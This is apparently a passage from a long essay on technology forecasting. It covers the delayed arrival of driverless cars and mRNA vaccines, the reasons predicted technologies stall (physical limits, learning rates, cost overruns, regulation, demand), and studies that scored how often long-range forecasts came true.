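The designer Norman Bel Geddes, who created General Motors' exhibit at the 1939 World's Fair, wrote in 1940 that the cars and highways of 1960 would correct the driver's mistakes automatically. In the 1950s General Motors steered test cars along a cable buried in the road. This approach avoided the need for computer vision, but it would have required rebuilding the roads.

A second wave of forecasts came in the 2010s. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a ride-hailing service by 2021 using cars without steering wheels. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

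In October 2020, Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project, started offering the public taxi rides with no driver in the Phoenix suburbs. Brin's forecast was therefore about three years too early, and Bel Geddes's about 60. Ford closed its driverless venture in 2022, and no company has close to a million robotaxis.

Better sensors, detailed maps and neural networks that recognise objects made the service possible. Progress was uneven. In a 2004 desert race held by the US military's research agency, the best vehicle covered about seven miles of a roughly 140-mile course. Five vehicles finished a similar race the next year, but a public taxi service in one suburb took another 15 years.

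The promoters of 2016 could have seen part of the difficulty, because researchers at RAND published a calculation that year of how much driving it would take to prove that a car was safe. American drivers have about 1.1 fatal accidents or deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet is no better, its chance of covering *m* miles without a death is e^(−*rm*), where *r* is that rate. The chance falls below 5 percent only when *rm* reaches about 3:

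3 ÷ 1.1 × 100 million ≈ 270 million miles

Waymo reached 270 million driverless miles in June 2026. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can show a reduction in injuries sooner. Waymo's own analysis finds 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) found that crashes involving Waymo's taxis in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, though most were minor and the company reports a falling crash rate per mile.

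Waymo now carries passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, San Diego, Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Atlanta, Nashville, Miami, Orlando, Tampa, Las Vegas and Denver.

| Date | Paid rides a week | Cities or areas |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 50,000 | A few |
| February 2026 | Over 400,000 | 6 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | About 10 |
| Early December 2026 | Over 500,000 | 15 |

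The February figure comes from Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), the March figure from Oh's *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, and the latest from Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). In February Waymo (2026) said it was "on track" for over a million rides a week by the end of the year. Ridership may have grown a good deal and still be reported as "over 500,000", but a company close to a million would probably have announced a higher number by now.

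The business is still fragile in other ways. Hong (2026) calculates in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $5.50 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In November, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several drove into a construction zone. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

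Baidu (2026) says its Apollo Go has a presence in 30 cities in China and abroad, but it is only testing in some of them, such as London and Hong Kong. It offers fully driverless rides in cities including Shenzhen and Dubai.

Bel Geddes and General Motors imagined private cars that would drive themselves on specially equipped highways. Passengers instead got self-driving taxis on ordinary city streets. Waymo has had to stop driving on highways, where the early planners thought it was natural to begin.

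### Messenger-RNA vaccines

Messenger RNA carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. A vaccine can use it to make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of a virus for a few days, so that the immune system learns to recognise the virus. In 1990 researchers at the University of Wisconsin injected messenger RNA into the muscles of mice, whose cells made the protein it encoded. Three years later a French group used messenger RNA to prime the immune systems of mice against influenza.

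These experiments led to no famous forecast that a vaccine would arrive by a particular year, and few people had heralded messenger RNA. Its 30 years of development are therefore not strictly a lag behind a forecast, and it belongs with the other three mainly as an example of slow arrival.

RNA breaks down quickly, has trouble entering cells, and can provoke inflammation because the immune system responds to it as it would to a virus. Researchers knew about the first two problems from the start, but the third became clear more gradually. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, showed that slightly altering one of RNA's building blocks prevented much of the immune reaction. Karikó had spent years failing to win grants for her work on messenger RNA, and the university had demoted her in 1995.

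Other researchers developed tiny fat droplets that protect RNA and carry it into cells. In 2018, regulators approved the first drug to use them, which contained a different kind of RNA. CureVac, a German company, later tested a Covid vaccine without Karikó and Weissman's alteration. It was about 48 percent effective, compared with about 95 percent for the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines. New variants and CureVac's lower dose may explain some of the difference, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the alteration.

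The pandemic created urgent demand and brought in a lot of public money. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December that year. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years in the 1960s, so a forecast based on that record in early 2020 would have been much too pessimistic.

The first big use of mRNA technology was in vaccines, though many of its backers had something else in mind. Karikó had hoped to make patients' cells produce proteins that would treat disease, and Moderna started with a similar aim. A vaccine is easier because it needs only a small amount of protein and one or two injections.

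### Comparing the lags

| Technology | First confident forecast | Date forecast | Public use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video calls | AT&T, 1970 | Three million subscribers by the mid-1980s | 2006, on Skype | About 20 years |
| Machine translation | Dostert, 1954 | 1957 to 1959 | 1997 to 2016, depending on quality | 38 to 57 years |
| Driverless cars | Bel Geddes, 1940 | 1960 | 2020, near Phoenix | 60 years |
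| Messenger-RNA vaccines | None with a date | None | 2020 | Not measurable; 30 years after the first mouse experiment |

### How to score the skeptic

Anyone who said in 1970 that AT&T would not have three million Picturephone subscribers by the mid-1980s was right. The prediction that people would never want to see each other on the telephone seemed equally sound for more than 30 years, but it was wrong. In 1992, Noll still reported no evidence of widespread demand. He was right about the market at the time, but the equipment was expensive, so the market could not show what people would do once the calls were free.

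The skeptics of machine translation made different kinds of claims. Pierce's committee said only that it saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation, a good forecast that is consistent with everything that happened later. Bar-Hillel claimed that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. He was wrong, although his advice would have served a customer well for decades. Skeptics should get credit for being right about the timing and lose credit for saying "never". Those who say "not yet" every year should be scored differently, since only the last of their forecasts will fail.

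The two questions also matter to different people. A company deciding whether to wire Pittsburgh for video needed to know about the next ten years, while a government deciding whether to pay for basic research had more reason to care whether the technology would ever work. For the government, a long wait was a weak reason to stop funding the research.

Skeptics can also cause some of the delay they are later credited with predicting. ALPAC's report ended most American funding for machine translation, and reviewers turned down Karikó's grant applications for messenger RNA research. The cut probably set machine translation back less than its supporters believed, because the computers and digital texts it needed did not exist until much later. The rejections may have mattered more for messenger RNA, where the decisive experiments were comparatively cheap.

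Video calls, machine translation, driverless cars and messenger-RNA vaccines are the usual examples of technologies that arrived decades late. They were chosen because they arrived, so they don't show how likely fusion power or air taxis are to do the same. To estimate that, a researcher would have to list every technology that was already overdue in, say, 1980 and count how many have arrived since.

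## Why predicted technologies stall

Whether an overdue technology eventually arrives depends partly on what is holding it up. A funding shortage may end with the next budget, while a physical constraint such as air resistance won't change. People usually blame physical limits, cost, regulation, weak demand, a missing complementary technology or unsteady funding. Each explanation implies a different pattern, so the case histories can provide evidence for or against it, though they can't show how common each cause is.

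### Physical limits

If a law of physics is the obstacle, progress should slow near a point that engineers can calculate, whatever the country or budget. Magnetic-levitation (maglev) trains fit this fairly well. Magnets lift the train off its track, which removes the friction of wheels on rails, and engineers hoped the trains would travel almost as fast as aircraft. But a fast train is held back mainly by air resistance. According to IEEE Electrification (2019), air resistance accounts for 70 percent of a high-speed train's traction energy at 200 kilometres per hour and 85 percent at 350. At 350, levitation can save at most the other 15 percent, and the magnets create some drag of their own.

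The energy needed to push through the air over each kilometre rises with the square of the speed. For the same train at 500 and at 300 kilometres per hour, the ratio is

(500 ÷ 300)² ≈ 2.8

Aircraft avoid much of this air resistance by flying where the air is thin. ASME's *5 Fantastic Technologies That We Still Don’t Have* adds that trains must slow down for curves, and that the maglev speed record of 375 miles per hour is only 17 above the record for a train on wheels. That comparison somewhat understates maglev's advantage, because ordinary high-speed services run far below the wheeled record. The line under construction in Japan should cut the trip from Tokyo to Nagoya from about 90 minutes to 40. Physics makes the extra speed expensive, as it did for Concorde, but not impossible.

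Few of the other cases ran into an absolute limit, though room-temperature fusion and the simplest perceptrons did. Fusion power and Drexler's assemblers break no known physical law. Assemblers, like machine intelligence in the 1960s, stalled because nobody knew a method that worked. The usual list of explanations omits this obstacle, which differs from a physical limit because a discovery can remove it.

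### Cost and the learning rate

When cost is the obstacle, the machine works and a few rich or state-backed customers buy it, but sales stay small unless the price falls. In the 1930s the American engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by 20 percent each time total production doubled. The general rule, known as Wright's law or the learning curve, is

cost = first-unit cost × (cumulative output)^(−b)

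The learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). Suppose the first unit costs $1 million:

| Learning rate | b | Cost of the 8th unit | Cost of the 1,024th unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.322 | $512,000 | $107,000 |
| 5% | 0.074 | $857,000 | $599,000 |
| −5% (costs rise) | −0.070 | $1.16 million | $1.63 million |

The number of times cumulative production doubles matters as much as how far costs fall with each doubling. Going from one solar panel to 1,024 takes ten doublings, and a factory makes that many panels in less than a day, while the whole world operates fewer than 450 nuclear power reactors.

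The formula is a useful check on promises. Uber's air-taxi plan depended on the price of an aircraft falling from $1.2 million to $200,000, a factor of six. That takes eight doublings of cumulative production at a learning rate of 20 percent, but 17 at 10 percent. If the first 100 aircraft cost $1.2 million each, manufacturers would have to build about 26,000 in total at the 20 percent rate, or 13 million at the 10 percent rate.

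Measured learning rates vary widely. Estimates for 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) imply rates of about 44 percent for transistors, 38 percent for memory chips, 23 percent for solar panels, 5 percent for wind turbines and 83 percent for milk. The milk figure is so high because cumulative production grew so slowly that it would take about a century to double, so a century of small annual cost reductions counts as the gain from one doubling.

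Researchers have tested how well such curves predict costs by hindcasting, which means fitting a curve to the early data and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) did this for 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. Wright's law forecast costs better than the other formulas they compared, but assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year worked almost as well. The two rules are hard to tell apart because cumulative production usually grows by a fairly steady percentage each year too.

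Lafond and colleagues worked out how fast the errors should grow. If production grows steadily and the yearly disturbances are independent, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ² ÷ m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to fit the curve. The first term comes from future disturbances and the second from misjudging the trend. With five past changes, the expression equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for one ten years ahead, so the typical error is five times as large. For solar panels, a ten-year forecast made this way would typically miss by a factor of a little more than two. That is good enough to tell a promising technology from a hopeless one, but not to name the year in which it becomes competitive.

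These tests are little help in judging technologies that never reached the market. Nagy and colleagues could include only products with at least ten years of price and production data, which excludes fusion plants and assemblers. A curve also does not prove that building more units will make them cheaper. Research, cheaper materials or bigger factories may have lowered the price, and the lower price may have raised sales. *A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power technologies* warns that a system may not get cheaper when one of its components does. Panels now make up a much smaller share of the cost of solar power than they did, so further savings on panels matter less.

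### Small units and large ones

In several studies, researchers have looked for a feature that would predict a technology's learning rate. Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020), in *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies*, compared 41 energy technologies, from home appliances to hydroelectric dams. On average, technologies with units ten times smaller had learning rates 1.5 percentage points higher. Technologies under 10 kilowatts tended to have rates above 17 percent, and those over 100 megawatts had rates below 11 percent.

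Such differences become very large over a long expansion. Sweerts and colleagues calculate that after about 20 doublings, a technology with a 4 percent learning rate costs 38 times as much as one that started at the same cost but has a 20 percent rate. But unit size explained only 22 percent of the variation in learning rates. Air conditioners and dams differ in many ways besides size, and the researchers question whether it is legitimate to compare such different categories.

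In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (2020), Wilson, Grubler and colleagues found a similar tendency and a somewhat better fit, with size accounting for about a third of the variation. The relation was about as strong after they removed the savings from building larger units. Technologies with cheaper units also tended to grow from 1 to 50 percent of their market faster. The likely reason is that small units allow many quick attempts, which also favoured electric rocket engines over fusion machines.

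Going bigger has sometimes worked very well, though. Wilson and colleagues report that larger plants account for almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. The engineers who enlarged reactors so quickly in the 1960s were following a strategy that had worked for the electricity industry for half a century. It failed for nuclear plants, perhaps because they are much more complicated. In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt attribute differences in learning to how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted to each customer or site. IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, explains that highly complex technologies are slow to refine because engineers find them very hard to simulate or test in a laboratory. This account seems more convincing than size alone, but researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure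 complexity.

### Budgets that could not be trusted

A technology can also stall because its builders expected it to cost much less than it did. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports that nine in ten of 258 transport projects in 20 countries went over budget. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, have since compared 11,011 projects of 23 types. They measured overruns from the final decision to build, after removing inflation. A selection of their results shows the range:

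| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that modularity explains the pattern. Solar farms, wind farms, pipelines and transmission lines repeat a standard part, and together they averaged a 12 percent overrun, against 54 percent for everything else. But the researchers ranked all 23 project types before choosing these four, which were the best performers. Roads, which they put in the other group, did almost as well as pipelines. Information technology makes up more than half of that group, and without it the group's average overrun falls to about 33 percent. The statistical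 test is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, although the gap between solar farms and nuclear plants does not depend on how the projects are grouped.

Overruns on computer projects are hard to explain with theories about physical construction. Most of these projects stay within 50 percent of their budget, but a few overrun so badly that they pull up the average. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) attributes these extreme overruns to hard-to-predict interactions between connected parts. Dividing software into modules does not help much if each module still depends on many others.

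The estimated cost of Japan's 286-kilometre maglev line from Tokyo to Nagoya has roughly doubled. The first estimate was ¥5.52 trillion. Central Japan Railway (JR Central), the builder, raised it to ¥7.04 trillion in 2021 and to ¥11 trillion in October 2025, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s Maglev Shinkansen Line’s Construction Costs Swell to ¥11 Trillion* (2025). The latest increase includes ¥2.3 trillion for past and expected price rises and ¥1.2 trillion for difficulties such as weaker ground than expected along the tunnels. Without the ¥2.3 trillion, the line would still be about 58 percent over its original budget. About 90 percent of the route runs through tunnels, so most of the money is going into tunnelling and other construction that would be expensive with any kind of train.

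### Regulation as cause and as response

If rules caused a stall, the technology should do better where rules are looser and recover when governments relax them. Storrs Hall's account of private flight is the best-known argument that regulation causes stalls. Besides the projects that regulators refuse, supporters of this argument can point out that a ban removes the reason to solve the problem behind it. While supersonic flight over land was illegal in the United States, manufacturers had little to gain from designing a quieter supersonic airliner.

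Critics reply that rules often address a harm that would have caused trouble anyway. Sonic booms had angered people in Oklahoma City years before the ban. Without the ban, airlines might have faced lawsuits and local protests. Concorde also lost most of its customers even on ocean routes, where it was allowed to fly at supersonic speed. Rules can also create a market. Wilson and colleagues point out that equipment for removing sulphur from power-station smoke spread under strong policy support even though its costs rose with experience.

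JR Central planned to open its maglev line between Tokyo and Nagoya in 2027, but in 2017 the governor of Shizuoka prefecture objected that a tunnel could reduce the flow of local rivers. His prefecture would bear this risk without getting a station. His successor approved the work in July 2026 after the company proposed countermeasures, according to News On Japan's *Shizuoka Approves Start of Maglev Construction After Nine-Year Dispute*. Building the 8.9-kilometre Shizuoka section will take more than ten years, so the earliest possible opening is now 2036.

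The dispute lasted nine years, as long as the delay, which supports the regulation thesis. But *Can Japan’s Maglev Line Project Stay on Track for 2036?* notes that other sections are also late, so an early agreement would probably not have kept the line on schedule for 2027. The concern about water was reasonable to investigate, but it is much more doubtful that this needed nine years.

Perovskites, a newer case, are crystalline materials that could make very light, flexible solar cells, but the best ones contain lead. Moody, Sesena and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Regulatory Requirements of Lead-Based Perovskite Photovoltaics*, tested samples under European and American rules on hazardous materials. They concluded that the rules conflict with some of the material's main attractions, including its low weight and its use in portable products. If these cells stall, both the rules and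 lead's toxicity will have played a part.

### Weak demand

A product that people do not want should sell badly even when it works and costs little. Very few of the cases fit that description. The economist John Kay gives one in *The future is not what it used to be*, which looks back at a 1967 list of expected innovations from the Hudson Institute, an American research group. The list included automated grocery and department stores, which Kay writes are "technically feasible, but we don't want them".

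He gives no sales figures or surveys to support this. Many shoppers have since accepted self-service checkouts and online grocery orders, which suggests they wanted some of the automation but not the shop the forecasters imagined. The Picturephone's early failure was also a poor guide to what people wanted.

Predicted technologies often stall because a rival takes away the demand. In the 1970s, enthusiasts for space settlement proposed that workers living in orbit would build solar collectors and beam the power down. Their slogan was "L5 by '95", after a stable point in the Moon's orbit. ASME argues that cheap solar panels on the ground have since removed much of the reason to go. Maglev had a similar problem because conventional trains kept getting faster while engineers were developing it. Forecasters tend to compare a new technology with today's version of the old one, which will have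 improved by the time the new one is ready.

### Missing complements and unsteady funding

A technology that lacks a complement, something else it needs to be useful, should stall for a long time and then spread quickly once another industry supplies it. Video calls followed this pattern when broadband arrived, as did machine translation when large collections of digital text became available. Cars are a partial exception to the finding that small units spread fast. Wilson and colleagues suggest that cars spread slowly because they required new roads and changes in how people lived. IIASA (2020), published by the institute where several of those researchers worked, makes the same point about electric cars and charging stations. Concorde is a counterexample because it failed commercially even though airports, fuel and trained pilots were all available.

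If unsteady funding causes technologies to stall, progress should follow the budget, and restoring the money should be enough to restart it. The evidence for this is weaker than researchers in the affected fields tend to think. NIF and ITER were delayed despite large budgets. Money returned to AI and machine translation after the cuts, but the big improvements also needed new methods and much faster computers. Governments often cut funding after a field has disappointed them, which makes it difficult to separate cause from effect. Messenger RNA fits the funding explanation better, because its early experiments were cheap and grant applications were rejected.

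### The cases against the causes

The ratings below are judgements, and someone who agrees with Hall would say that rules were the main reason flying cars stalled. "Method" means that nobody yet knew how to make the technology work well enough.

| Technology | Physics | Method | Cost | Rules | Demand | Complements | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-temperature fusion | Main | – | – | – | – | – | – |
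| Fusion power | – | Main | Part | – | Part | – | Part |
| Nuclear power | – | – | Main | Part | Main | – | – |
| Supersonic airliners | Part | – | Main | Part | Part | – | – |
| Flying cars | Part | – | Main | Part | Part | Part | – |
| Machine intelligence, to 1974 | – | Main | – | – | – | Main | Part |
| Molecular assemblers | – | Main | – | – | – | Part | Part |
| Video calls | – | – | Main | – | Part | Main | – |
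| Machine translation | – | Main | – | – | – | Main | Part |
| Driverless cars | – | Main | Part | Part | – | Part | – |
| Maglev trains | Part | – | Main | Part | Part | – | – |

Cost was usually the main obstacle for machines that already worked, while the others usually stalled because no one knew how to make them work. Rules and funding contributed to many of the stalls, but neither seems to have been enough on its own to cause any of them. These causes also overlap. Air resistance raises an airline's fuel bill, and a safety rule can create extra labour for a builder. Other technologies have succeeded despite the same obstacles, as cars did without good roads, so an obstacle alone is not enough to predict failure.

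Physical limits were the easiest obstacles to foresee. An engineer in 1960 could have calculated the drag on a maglev train or the power an aircraft needs to hover. Missing supporting technology and infrastructure were also fairly easy to foresee. AT&T knew how much line capacity video calls needed, though nobody in 1970 could have predicted when cheap connections would reach ordinary homes.

Forecasters could have predicted the direction of the cost errors better than their size. A planner today can look up how far similar projects ran over budget, but those who promised cheap reactors in the 1950s had no such record. A new technology also has no data on how fast its cost falls as more units are built, and its unit size and complexity give only a rough idea of that rate.

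The harm that leads to regulation is often predictable, but the politics are much harder to predict. The Oklahoma City tests showed the harm seven years before Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner, and the rules on lead were in force before anyone sold perovskite panels in quantity. But a planner in 2011 could hardly have known that one governor would hold up a railway for most of a decade. Demand is easy to test at today's price, as AT&T's public booths showed, but very hard to test at a price nobody can yet offer. Budgets many years ahead are guesswork, so a careful forecaster would state the funding that a predicted date depends on.

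A technology's arrival is hardest to predict when it depends on a method no one has found. Simon and Newell could have known in 1957 that no program understood ordinary language, but they could not have calculated how long it would take to find a method that worked.

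## How often long-range technology forecasts came true

A few people have scored collections of long-range forecasts, those made at least ten years ahead, to see how often they came true. The success rates range from 3 percent to 76 percent or more, and much of the difference comes from how the forecasts were chosen and scored.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade these forecasts.

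*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the five-point scale that judges used: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for a wrong prediction and 5 for an absurd one. A forecast counted as right if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard. Cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers got the best marks. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives got some of the worst.

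The rule is strict when judges disagree. If five judges rate a forecast 2 and three rate it 3, the average is 2.4 and the forecast counts as a failure, although most of the judges thought it had come true. The judges disagreed most about vague entries, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the field. Albright reports that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with 50 percent or less in every other field. He thinks computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967 while its capabilities grew. Storrs Hall's comparison of old predictions suggests a similar pattern.

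Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that a responsible expert could be found to argue that each innovation had "a great likelihood" of arriving by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95 percent of cases. Muehlhauser prefers to read this as a prediction that 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations would arrive, though he also considers a milder reading, in which each had a 65 to 90 percent chance. He bases his preference on the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies chances of 17 to 83 percent, so innovations on the main list should have had chances above 83 percent.

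With 45 of 100 right, the Brier score for each reading is easy to work out:

- 90 percent on every item: 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45
- 65 percent on every item: 0.45 × 0.12 + 0.55 × 0.42 ≈ 0.29
- 50 percent on every item: 0.25

Even on the mildest reading, Kahn and Wiener would have done better to say 50 percent every time.

### The 435 forecasts that Mullins checked

Muehlhauser, who was then studying long-range forecasting for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), commissioned a larger study. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) drew 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They covered population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment as well as technology. Mullins's team found enough evidence to check 435 of them.

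A forecast was a hit if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon, the number of years it looked ahead. A ten-year forecast could be three years out in either direction, and a 30-year forecast could be nine years out. By this rule 152 forecasts were hits, or 35 percent. Technology did about as well as the rest, with 47 hits in 128, or 37 percent. (The hits that Mullins lists by subject add up to only 147, so the technology figure may be slightly too low.)

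The success rate would be 20 percent if all 326 forecasts that the team did not check were wrong, and 63 percent if all were right. Neither is likely, but there is no good reason to assume that forecasts with missing evidence did as well as the others.

Forecasts more than 20 years ahead were right 36 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for ten-year forecasts. The comparison favors longer forecasts because the rule allows them a larger error. For example, a 30-year forecast that was eight years out counts as correct, but a ten-year forecast that was four years out does not.

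Mullins's test does not support her conclusion that every forecasting method did better than an uninformed guess. She tested whether methods were significantly worse than guessing, and failing to find that a method is worse does not prove that it is better. Expert panels scored 17 percent in the comparison, below the 21 percent she calculated for an uninformed guess.

The 21 percent is also too low. Mullins assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, so a guess *t* years ahead would succeed with probability

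(1 + 0.6*t*) ÷ 59

She averaged this over horizons from 1 to 36 years, but the study included only forecasts of ten years or more. The average from 10 to 36 years is 25 percent. The forecasts as a whole still beat that figure, but the figure depends on the odd assumption that every predicted event must happen within the 59 years.

### The RAND panel of 1964

The weakest of the larger sets of forecasts came from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer used the Delphi method, sending experts a series of questionnaires about the future. About half of the experts had no connection with RAND.

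Mullins counts 11 hits among the RAND panel's 61 checked forecasts, which is 18.0 percent, but her table gives 16.4 percent, the figure for 10 hits. The percentage is probably the error, because the hits for all the documents add up to the total of 152 only if the panel had 11. The table also gives 6.7 percent for a 1990 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but that report had 4 hits in 15 forecasts, which is 26.7 percent. With both percentages corrected, the RAND panel has the lowest score of any document with more than one checked forecast.

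Some of the panel's failed forecasts are hard to interpret. The panel expected soldiers to have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, but the bazooka, which fits that description, dates from 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast, since the experts must have known about bazookas. The panel also predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether this would include a machine that can only pass IQ tests, or one that beats people at chess.

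Nearly all the expert panel forecasts in the study come from this one RAND document, so their low success rate could reflect RAND's choice of questions rather than the panel method. Forecasts based on numerical trends did better, at 48 percent correct, but they were often about easier subjects, such as the growth of cities.

### Events that have no date error

Mullins also reports that long-range forecasts are equally likely to put an event too early or too late. This seems to conflict with the history of fusion, where every forecast whose date has passed was too early.

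Most of the conflict is explained by which forecasts she included. A date error is the gap between the predicted year and the actual one, so an event that has not happened has no date error. The calculation covers 236 of the 435 forecasts. It leaves out another 187 because the event had not happened or because the team did not look for dates for that kind of forecast. If someone forecasts ten technologies, and two arrive three years early, two arrive three years late and six never arrive, the average date error is zero, even though most of the forecasts were far too optimistic.

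Some of the 187 forecasts concern quantities, such as an economy's growth rate over a particular decade. These cannot come true later, so they are not late arrivals. But a forecast of fusion power by 2000 would be among the missing cases.

The remaining 12 forecasts were off by more than 23 years, and Mullins removed them as outliers. In nine of them the event came much earlier than predicted, and in five of those nine it had happened before the forecast was published. On average, events in the forecasts she kept came about a year earlier than predicted, or nearly two years earlier with the outliers included.

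The expert panels were much too optimistic about what would happen, as only 22 of their 61 forecasts had come true at all. But excluding outliers, Mullins found that the events that did occur happened about six years earlier than predicted, so the successes alone would make the experts look cautious.

### Military technology in 2020

Among formal studies, the highest score is for forecasts of military technology. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 that five writers made in the 1990s. One source was a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with fractions in between.

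The average mark was 0.76, which Kott and Perconti describe as 76 percent accuracy. They also got 81 percent by counting any forecast that was at least half true as right, and 89 percent by requiring only that a forecast point to a promising area of research where people have made significant progress. If a forecast has to be more than half true, the figure falls to 73 percent, or 59 of the 81 forecasts.

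This is a much better record than Mullins found, but the test was easier to pass. A technology counted as available if any developed country had a tested prototype, sold the system or used it experimentally, regardless of its cost or how widely it was adopted. By that standard, the forecast that airliners would fly at twice the speed of sound was entirely right, and so was any forecast that someone would build a flying car.

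Some forecasts also contradicted each other, so at least one of them was likely to be right. For example, one author said that no aircraft would carry laser weapons, while two others expected an airborne laser that could destroy enemy aircraft. On the other hand, the assessors graded the forecasts before 2020, so they may have marked a few as wrong that came true just in time.

Forecasts about sensing, communication and information did better than those about weapons, vehicles and protection, with average marks of 0.87 and 0.65. Albright found a larger gap in the same direction. Two studies with different judges and periods are fairly good evidence that information technology was easier to forecast in the late twentieth century, but weaker evidence about why.

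Kott and Perconti compare their result with that of Fye and colleagues (2013), who worked for the same firm as Mullins and used the same 30 percent rule. Fye and colleagues found that 38 to 39 percent of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead came true, but only 14 percent of longer-range ones. Mullins's figure for long-range technology forecasts, 37 percent, is more than twice as high. The choice of documents is a likely explanation, since Open Philanthropy selected Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigour.

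### Futurists and science-fiction writers

In 2022, Arb Research, a consultancy, scored the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The three were famous for their fiction, so choosing them was a reasonable way to avoid picking people remembered for good forecasts. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and excluded their novels. Asimov and Clarke were correct about half the time, and Heinlein about 35 percent of the time.

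Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty, from things that people already knew to leaps that no existing trend suggested. This matters for Heinlein because some of his successes were very safe, such as his prediction that nobody would travel through time. He also said in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would conquer it.

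Assessments of Ray Kurzweil's predictions differ widely. He has claimed that 86 percent were right. In one widely repeated version of this claim, 115 of 147 were correct and 12 more were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Without those 12, the figure is 78 percent. A blogger who checked a list of his predictions on Wikipedia found that only 7 percent were right. Two other projects assessed his 1999 predictions for 2009 and 2019, and their results suggest that he was too optimistic overall but had some notable successes.

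The same blogger gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy score of 3 percent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent. These names came from Wikipedia's list of futurists, and several others on it made predictions too vague to score. The blogger then added people remembered for good predictions, who did better, as expected. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50 percent, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's bold claims, scored 100 percent.

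Language models may greatly reduce the work of such marking. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. For *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave one Asimov article to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and asked it to find and mark the technology predictions. It found 10 of the 14 that Arb had listed and gave seven of them the same mark as Arb. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the marks closer to Arb's, so the agreement on a fresh article might be lower. The number of predictions the model found varied between 12 and 17 from run to run. Newer models would probably be more consistent, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a correct prediction.

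### Why the scores differ so much

| Who marked the forecasts | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | Average mark of 2 or lower | 45% |
| Mullins | 435 on many subjects | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, over 10 years ahead | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | Working system in any developed country, with partial credit | 76% |
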